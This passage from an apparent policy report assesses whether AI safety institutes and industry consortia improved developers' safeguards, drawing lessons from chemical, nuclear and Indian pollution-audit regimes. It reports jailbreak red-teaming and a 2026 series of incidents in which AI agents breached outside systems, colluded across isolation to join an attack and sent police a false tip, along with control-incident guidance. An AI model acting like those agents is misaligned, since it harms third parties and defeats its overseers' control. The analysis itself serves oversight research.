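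Those months can still be valuable. If a model can find a new kind of software flaw, defenders can use the delay to repair their systems before attackers have a similar tool. To show that this had happened, researchers would need to know how quickly defenders made their repairs and how many attacks they avoided, and they can't work out either from the time an expert needs to break a chatbot.

Testing has risks as well as benefits. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that UK AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its own tests.

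### Two companies as the main witnesses

Several organisations have stated that institutes improved developers' safeguards, but their statements rely heavily on two posts, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. NIST referred readers to these posts for descriptions of the improvements on 25 September 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute did so when the posts were published. OpenAI later repeated in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work with the institutes had "led to concrete improvements in our systems". None of these statements is an independent check on the companies' accounts.

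The institutes know what they found and could have objected if the companies had misrepresented it. Beaumont also credits UK AISI with driving "concrete mitigations". But an institute that depends on public money and on access that companies grant voluntarily has its own reasons to call the relationship a success.

The companies' admissions of flaws are more believable than their claims of quick repairs. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing flaw, so OpenAI's admission that an attacker could have impersonated its users is strong evidence that the flaw existed. The claim that the repair took one business day needs more support, because a quick repair makes the company look good. The centre could provide that support by publishing the date of its report and the result of a retest.

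The companies also chose which cases to describe. OpenAI reported that some of UK AISI's findings led to one kind of repair and some to another. That would be true if OpenAI had fixed every flaw, or if it had fixed half of them and judged the rest unimportant. Because the institutes report to developers in confidence, outsiders cannot count the flaws that remain.

### What would have happened without the institutes?

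Developers have many other ways to find flaws. OpenAI ran three testing campaigns on its safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours, alongside UK AISI's work on biological misuse. Anthropic pays members of the public who report weaknesses and uses specialist teams. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private organisations to search for jailbreaks, and they found none that met its criteria for a serious jailbreak.

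Automated testing has become a large part of this effort. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on A100 processors. The company also trained Astra to resist attacks generated by OpenAI's own models. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, Astra refused to give unsafe help 97.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's attacker models designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Still, it suggests that developers can make large improvements using mainly their own methods.

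OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. If the institutes found some of those jailbreaks, their past work may have continued to improve new models without credit, so counting only the fixes that name an institute would understate their influence.

The case that an institute contributes something distinct is strongest where the institute has unusual skills. The attack on ChatGPT Agent combined expertise in conventional computer security and in AI, and the centre's own specialists nearly dismissed the flaws as harmless. OpenAI's other testers might have missed the flaws for some time, or might have found them the following week.

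What matters for safety is whether attackers would have found the flaw before the developer's other testers did. Suppose that, without the institute, those testers would have taken an average of three months and attackers an average of twelve. If each discovery is equally likely at any moment, the chance that attackers would have found it first is:

(1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 1/3) = 20%

With these invented figures, an institute that reported five such flaws immediately would prevent about one case in which attackers found the flaw first. If the other testers would also have taken twelve months, the chance of preventing such a case rises to 50% for each flaw. An institute therefore adds most when it looks for flaws that attackers might find and the developer's other testers probably would not.

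### How to compare developers with and without testing

The simplest comparison would be for a separate team to attack models that an institute had tested and models that it had not, and record how long each safeguard lasted. But the developers that cooperate with institutes may also spend the most on safeguards. UK AISI found that a safeguard's strength depends largely on company effort, so tested models could do better even if the tests had no effect.

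Comparing changes within one company would remove some of this bias. Suppose an institute tests a developer's biological safeguards but not its fraud safeguards. Over a year, the time needed to break the biological safeguards rises from one hour to eight, and the time needed to break the fraud safeguards rises from one hour to two. The estimated effect of testing is the difference between these increases, seven hours minus one, or six hours. This estimate would be right only if both would have improved by the same amount without testing, which is doubtful because developers have their own reasons to concentrate on biological safeguards.

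It would be fairer for an institute that cannot test every safeguard at once to choose at random which to test first. A separate team could then attack all the safeguards before the institute starts testing the rest. Even a small trial could be informative. If four of eight similar systems were tested early, the chance that all four would withstand the attacks better than the other four by luck is 1 in 70. But delaying a test could leave a dangerous flaw open, so the institute should choose at random only between tests that it would have had to postpone anyway.

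Records of individual flaws could answer the narrower question of whether a developer fixes flaws reported by an institute as often and as quickly as flaws of similar severity reported by its own staff or a private tester. For each flaw, the developer could log who found it, how serious it was, when it was reported and when the fix was ready. Slower fixes for flaws reported by institutes would suggest either that companies gave those reports lower priority or that the flaws were harder to fix.

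Fix rates alone would not show whether other testers would have found the same flaws. To find out, the institute and the developer's other testers would have to test the same version of a model without seeing each other's results. If the institute found 12 flaws and the others found 40, with nine on both lists, the institute would have found three that the others missed. Those three could matter more than the other nine, or they could matter less because institutes often work with inside information and privileges that a real attacker would not have.

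Neither the two September 2025 accounts nor the *Frontier AI Trends Report*'s chapter on safeguards contains such a comparison. Some of the data needed for one already exists. OpenAI tracks the flaws its private testers find and whether it has fixed them, while UK AISI has measured how long its experts take to break different systems. The companies and the institutes could publish who found each flaw, how severe it was and the relevant dates without explaining how the attacks worked.

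## Have consortia changed what developers do?

No developer appears to have announced that it fixed a particular flaw because a consortium reported it. OpenAI did announce such a fix after the US centre's work on ChatGPT Agent. Judged on the same ladder of evidence as the institutes, consortia have clearly published guidance and exchanged information, but most claims that this changed a model or a safeguard come from the consortia themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum keep more of their public promises than other companies do, but it is much harder to tell whether membership is the reason.

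### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

All six members of the Forum have published safety frameworks.

| Company | Joined the Forum | First published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | December 2023 |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | February 2025 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 |

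Microsoft belonged to the Forum for more than 18 months before it published a safety framework. A government deadline explains the timing better than Forum membership does. In Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published theirs within about a week of the summit's opening.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum, one day before they made the Seoul promises to governments. Comparing either company's conduct before and after it joined therefore cannot separate the effect of membership from the effect of the promises.

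Some companies outside the Forum made the same promise at Seoul. xAI, Cohere and Naver published frameworks, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (called Zhipu AI when it made the promise) to publish a full one. The Forum's members therefore have a better record, at six out of six. However, the Forum admits only companies that publish their guidelines for managing risk, so companies willing to write a framework were always more likely to join.

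The Forum may have had more influence on what the frameworks contain. It published a brief on their components in November 2024, three months before the Paris deadline, and began publishing longer reports in April 2025, in time for later revisions. However, no company seems to have confirmed this influence by identifying a passage that it added because of a Forum brief.

### Sixteen companies and their White House pledges

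In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept the commitments.

They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, so actions it had not disclosed did not count.

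The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off date.

Companies scored lowest on protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eleven of them scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9%. The individual scores support the lower figure, since three companies met two indicators and two others apparently met one, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48. Companies have good reason to withhold some security details, which could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

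MIT Technology Review had earlier reached similar conclusions with a simpler method. In 2024 it asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on red teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

### Why Forum members scored higher

The Forum's six members took the top six places.

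| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other companies | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

Forum members scored about 34 percentage points higher than non-members. However, all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so the study can barely separate the effect of membership from that of early commitment. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, but this is weak evidence for an effect of membership because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, leaving few people to carry out its commitments.

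A small part of the gap came from the scoring method. Seven companies received a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, mostly because they were members of this one. If all six members earned the point that way, the point accounts for about three of the gap's 34 percentage points. Some commitments also suited large developers better than other signatories. For example, a promise to protect unreleased weights has little relevance to a company that trains few models of its own.

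Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, each scored 66.7%, while the four founders averaged 78.3%. This gap could mean that membership improves a company's conduct over time, or that the companies most concerned about safety founded the Forum.

The study's findings on the NIST consortium are less favorable. All 16 companies belonged to it, and each earned a point for having joined a body where companies could share information. But Wang and colleagues could not establish that companies shared information about risks there, and they found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, and they earned it through their testing agreements with the US institute rather than through the consortium.

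### Better grades and weaker promises in 2026

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts set the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Forum's members again ranked highest. The four that the experts graded averaged about 2.1 on the American grade-point scale, where a C is worth 2, and the other five companies averaged about 0.6. The experts did not grade Amazon or Microsoft. The ranking for safety frameworks alone was almost the same, from a B− for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

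These grades depend more on judgement than the White House scores do, because each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and companies earn marks on two of its 37 indicators for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, but the gap between the groups is too wide for those two indicators to explain.

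According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. This counts against the Forum, whose membership criteria do not require a firm promise to pause. There is no public sign that the Forum objected to these changes.

The index also links the frameworks to the law. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and all but xAI were Forum members. This suggests that legal deadlines prompt companies to act whether or not they belong to the Forum, much as the Seoul deadline did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before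 governments had a durable replacement.

### Which consortium products do companies use?

Labels for AI-generated media are the clearest case of companies using a consortium's work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains a technical standard for recording where an image, video or audio file came from. Companies also scored higher on marking such files than on any other White House commitment, averaging 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

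Eight of the 16 companies did make them. Six of the eight sat on the C2PA's steering committee and received full marks. The other two, Apple and Stability AI, had no connection with the C2PA and were the only companies in the study to receive less than full marks, with Apple scoring zero.

Outsiders can check a file for a C2PA label, so this evidence is better than a company's assurance that it found a document helpful. It does not prove that the coalition caused the labelling, because a company that already planned to label its images had good reason to join. Companies also earned credit under one of the indicators for working with industry peers and standards bodies. The standard helps people recognise synthetic media, which is a different problem from preventing AI-assisted cyber-attacks.

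Partnership on AI's guidance on synthetic media covers some of the same topics, and case studies by its supporters also document its use. But each supporter wrote its own case study, and a broadcaster or developer can describe how its existing practice fits the guidance without having changed anything.

The public evidence on the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel consists mainly of two statements by the Forum. In February 2026 it claimed only that sharing had supported its members' safety work. By May it was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum did not describe any of the improvements or explain what had happened between the two statements.

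The May brief lists nine ways members may use the information they receive, all limited to safety and security. For example, a member could use a competitor's report of a jailbreak to write a new test, or to generate artificial training data that corrects the same weakness in its own model. These rules make it plausible that a warning could lead a developer to fix its model, but they are not evidence that this has happened.

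Journalists have reported only one specific use, the exchange about distillation, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributed to people familiar with the matter. That exchange is weak evidence about whether a company would also share a finding that was embarrassing or expensive for it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 tested both consortia and government institutes. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. About half affected an outside party. The executive counts more than 80 cases but does not list them in the article.

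| Incident | Who disclosed or confirmed it | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests that began in April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Three months or more for the earliest tests |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to police in Philadelphia, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days before anyone detected it |
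| OpenAI agents breach an Australian government system | OpenAI | 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies in May | Google | About four months before Google confirmed it |
| Agents take unsanctioned actions online during UK AISI's own tests | UK AISI, in August | Not known |

The Hugging Face attack came to light fastest, and the victim was the first to disclose it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had its own security staff and a strong reason to investigate. A police department that receives one false tip is much less likely to recognise what it is dealing with.

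No consortium or government institute appears to have discovered any of the developers' incidents. This does not mean that the institutes' tests failed, because their agreements mostly cover models that a developer is preparing to release, and these agents were running inside the developers' own training and testing systems, where no outside body was watching. UK AISI's disclosure shows that a government tester can lose control of an agent too, and it is to the institute's credit that it admitted this.

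After the first incident, OpenAI could have used the Forum's channel in July to warn the other members about what to look for, since the channel's scope includes models that act autonomously. It may have done so, but neither OpenAI nor the Forum seems to have said. A warning would not automatically have reached xAI or Hugging Face, since neither is a member.

The developers themselves decided to pause work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. There is no sign that a consortium or an institute asked for any of these pauses.

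By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their pledges to pause, yet both paused within three months. A company with a weaker pledge can evidently still act when its agents have attacked someone. But the earlier pledges were meant to stop development before a model became dangerous, and these pauses came after people outside the companies had been affected.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation came from two nonprofit research groups. OpenAI invited two employees of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which studies ways to control them. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR belongs to the NIST consortium, but the invitation came directly from OpenAI.

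METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. When they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set.

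OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

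The largest gap was that the investigators could examine what the agents had done, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report until it was published, on the same day as their own. So no outsider confirmed that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that allowed the attack. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

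METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI granted part of this voluntarily and could decline next time.

### Ten practices from three agencies and a task group

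The clearest joint product of the consortium and institute approaches is the October 2026 guidance on AI agents, which three federal agencies wrote with comments from the NIST consortium's Task Group 8. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which developers test models.

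Its most useful contribution may be its definition of a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If an attacker tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it does not count. The National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

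The practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting. A developer should:

- start or resume a training run only when senior leaders accept the risk, and have outside auditors assess its controls;
- keep its monitoring systems and logs out of the agents' reach;
- preserve the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened, and check whether similar agents were involved;
- prove that its strengthened controls work before it restarts the agents;
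- notify the people whose systems were affected, and voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to the US centre and the NSA.

Several of these address problems from the summer. If developers had monitored their agents more closely, someone might have noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police in less than 72 days. A reporting rule could not have helped until someone had noticed the tip.

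It is hard to tell how much the consortium contributed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST had planned the guidance after a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST intended Task Group 8 to bring together organisations that build and test highly capable agents, which would know which controls fail in practice. But NIST has not published the members' comments, so outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final text to see what the members changed, or whether they made it stricter or milder.

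In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum asked for precise definitions of an incident. It also wanted companies to share near-misses voluntarily, because it feared that broad legal duties would discourage them from raising early warnings. The practices match both requests. The Forum belongs to the consortium and may have influenced this, but the agencies had no power to require reporting, so they had little choice but to ask for it.

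TechRadar's contributor objects that the guidance addresses developers and offers little to their victims. None of the outside organisations on the article's list was training or testing an agent when it was affected. These organisations may also lose the evidence they need, because many companies delete their security logs after 90 days, and Google took about four months to confirm the breach in May. The objection is fair, but the practice of notifying affected parties would address part of it if developers followed it quickly. The agencies set no date for informing the public and ask only that developers do so "as early as feasible".

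### Has anyone adopted the practices?

By early December 2026, seven weeks after publication, no developer appears to have announced adopting the ten practices. Seven weeks is a short time, though, and a company might follow the practices without saying so. Some developers already did part of what the agencies recommend. OpenAI had brought in outside investigators and paused training before the guidance existed, so if it does the same after another incident, the guidance may not be the reason.

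The practices may also spread without any announcement. A National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that ignored them could then have to explain why to a court or an insurer. The article's lead author is a lawyer who contributes to a NIST consortium task force, so she knows the subject well but is not a detached observer. No contract or court decision yet supports the prediction.

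A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, a small news outlet. The bill would not affect developers that do not supply the Pentagon.

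## What do older industries suggest about who should do what?

Experience in older industries suggests that a voluntary safety body works best alongside a regulator that can punish companies, and that private auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them. For AI, this favours having public testers check for the most dangerous capabilities and private auditors, under public rules, do much of the rest. The evidence comes from a chemical industry code, an inspection body for nuclear plants and a trial with pollution auditors in India. The trial gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect because it alone assigned its arrangements at random.

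### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, after accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The companies' trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

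Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not limit how much a company could pollute. They required continuing reductions in waste, for instance, which a company could achieve by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

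*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by the management researchers King and Lenox, compared the programme's members with other chemical companies. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it on the difference between its actual and predicted emissions.

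Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study therefore gives no evidence that the programme helped its members improve, but it does not establish that the programme held them back. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction that it would have made anyway.

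King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing the work. Membership also made careful and careless companies look alike, so outsiders found it harder to put pressure on the worst. An industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said the industry had by then replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

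### INPO and the regulator behind it

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors each plant's operating data and sends teams to inspect it. Ho Nieh, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that this process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

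In a presentation at Stanford, INPO's former chief executive James Ellis listed the sources of its influence over members, including numerical grades, confidentiality, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates. Insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Poor practice can therefore raise a utility's insurance costs even if the public never sees its grade.

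The NRC can also close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. INPO made only two such referrals in about two decades, but every operator knew it could make another.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no study can fully separate INPO's effects from the NRC's.

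INPO is also having trouble attracting newcomers. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, which gives an established utility a strong reason to learn how others avoid shutdowns. A start-up with no working reactor does not yet face that cost.

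The NRC has been planning fewer inspections, which Nieh justifies partly by the industry's strong safety culture. But INPO's advice has force partly because the NRC stands behind it, so weakening the NRC could also weaken INPO. The two work closely together, and in May 2026 they issued a joint report on American nuclear safety, the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

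After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of the presidential commission said that it might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Such a body would have supplemented strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### Gujarat, where the regulator's auditors stopped working for the polluters

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. On paper, auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

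Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. They assigned about half of the plants at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements.
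- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers called these repeat visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably inventing some of their readings. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, while backchecks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

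The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors were not the reason for the drop. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 but remained statistically detectable.

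The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the plants expected the regulator to act on them.

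The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot establish how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, however, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports that Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. These requirements were only part of the package that Duflo and colleagues tested, and the trial cannot show how well part of the package works alone.

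### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Like Responsible Care, the Frontier Model Forum requires procedures but sets no common limit. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more, but the Forum seems to have attracted a different kind of company, since its members scored higher than other companies on keeping their promises to the White House. However, those scores relied on companies' own accounts, so they are closer to Responsible Care's self-assessments than to measured emissions.

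The chemical study was possible because US law required factories to report their toxic releases. AI developers have no comparable duty to report how often their safeguards fail or how many people misuse their models. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them.

INPO's methods could transfer to AI more easily than its circumstances. Developers could send experienced engineers to inspect each other's training and testing systems, give confidential grades and let insurers use the results. But the United States has no AI equivalent of the NRC, since no federal agency has a general power to stop the release of a model that fails a safety test. The European Commission comes closer, with its powers under the AI Act.

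Competition is another obstacle. Regulation limited economic competition among the utilities that founded INPO, so a power company in Georgia lost little if one in Ohio copied its maintenance routine. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival could learn a lot about a company's next product. Inspectors borrowed from universities or retired from industry would reduce this problem, though they would know less about the newest systems.

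Gujarat's lesson about incentives probably transfers most easily, because an auditor in any industry who wants repeat business has a reason to please the client. But auditors in Gujarat compared their readings with a numerical legal limit. AI safety auditors have no agreed numerical limit on how much help a model may give with a cyber-attack, so they could interpret a result leniently without falsifying anything.

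Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms at work in each year of the trial. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. If a regulator had only three suitable auditors to draw from, a developer would soon know all of them, and each would expect to work with that developer again.

Factories knew in advance when their auditors would come and could run more cleanly that day, which is why unannounced backchecks were useful. AI testers face a harder version of this problem when a model can detect a test, because the model may behave differently even if its developer had no warning.

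### Nine auditing regimes compared

If both public and private auditors have a role, governments still have to decide which tests each should run. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a pattern in nine existing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU.

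Stein and colleagues measured how critical an audit is in four ways:

- **Harm to outsiders:** how badly a failure could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. A failure at a nuclear plant scores high, and one in a radio device scores low.
- **Uncertainty about the risk:** how poorly experts understand it. The researchers estimated this partly from how many of the relevant international standards were still in development.
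- **Cost of verification:** how much work it takes to check a company's claims. An aircraft needs physical trials, while an auditor can check many accounts from documents.
- **Sensitivity of information:** how much damage the audit material could do if it leaked.

They also divided every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence, and judging it. Different bodies can carry out different steps. For radio devices, private laboratories collect and judge the evidence, while the government mostly supervises the laboratories. In aviation, the government is heavily involved in all three steps.

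Across the nine regimes, public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were highly critical and a few companies dominated the market. Governments relied more on private auditors where many companies needed routine checks. Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues argue that a government choosing an AI auditor should first ask how critical the audit is, then who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do it.

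The rule gives public bodies a direct part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, such as to its internal workings. Private firms can audit a developer's governance and most of its security under public oversight. They can also run standard question sets that need only an ordinary customer's access.

| Type of audit | A question it might answer | Suggested auditor | Estimated effort per model |
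|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Did managers follow the company's own risk procedures? | Private firm under public oversight | 1–2 people for 1–4 weeks to document risk management |
| Security | Could an intruder steal the model? | Private firm, with a public body for the most sensitive parts | 2–5 people for a month to run the tests |
| Benchmark | How well does the model answer a standard set of questions? | Private evaluator under public oversight | 1–3 people for a week |
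| Adversarial test with deep access | Can experts get dangerous help from it? | Public body, or experts it appoints | 10–100 people for a month |

The effort estimates date from the first half of 2024 and describe what Stein and colleagues expected within one to three years if the risks proved serious.

### Would AI need hundreds of public auditors?

Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They divided the number of auditing staff in established regimes by each industry's revenue, then applied the result to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

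| American regime | Public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

"Hundreds" is a reasonable reading of the middle of this range, but the method is fragile. The highest figure comes from scaling up about 40 nuclear specialists in a tiny market by a factor of more than 40. The ratio for aircraft safety, about 29 auditors per billion dollars, would imply roughly 2,900 people if AI revenue reached $100 billion, even if the industry still had only a handful of developers. The figure for company accounts is too low because it counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission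 but not the staff of the separate board that inspects accounting firms.

The researchers called their estimates rough and acknowledged that an industry's size may not match its need for audits. More importantly, they admitted that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. They assumed that a regime is effective if its auditors suit the risks, and described who audits what.

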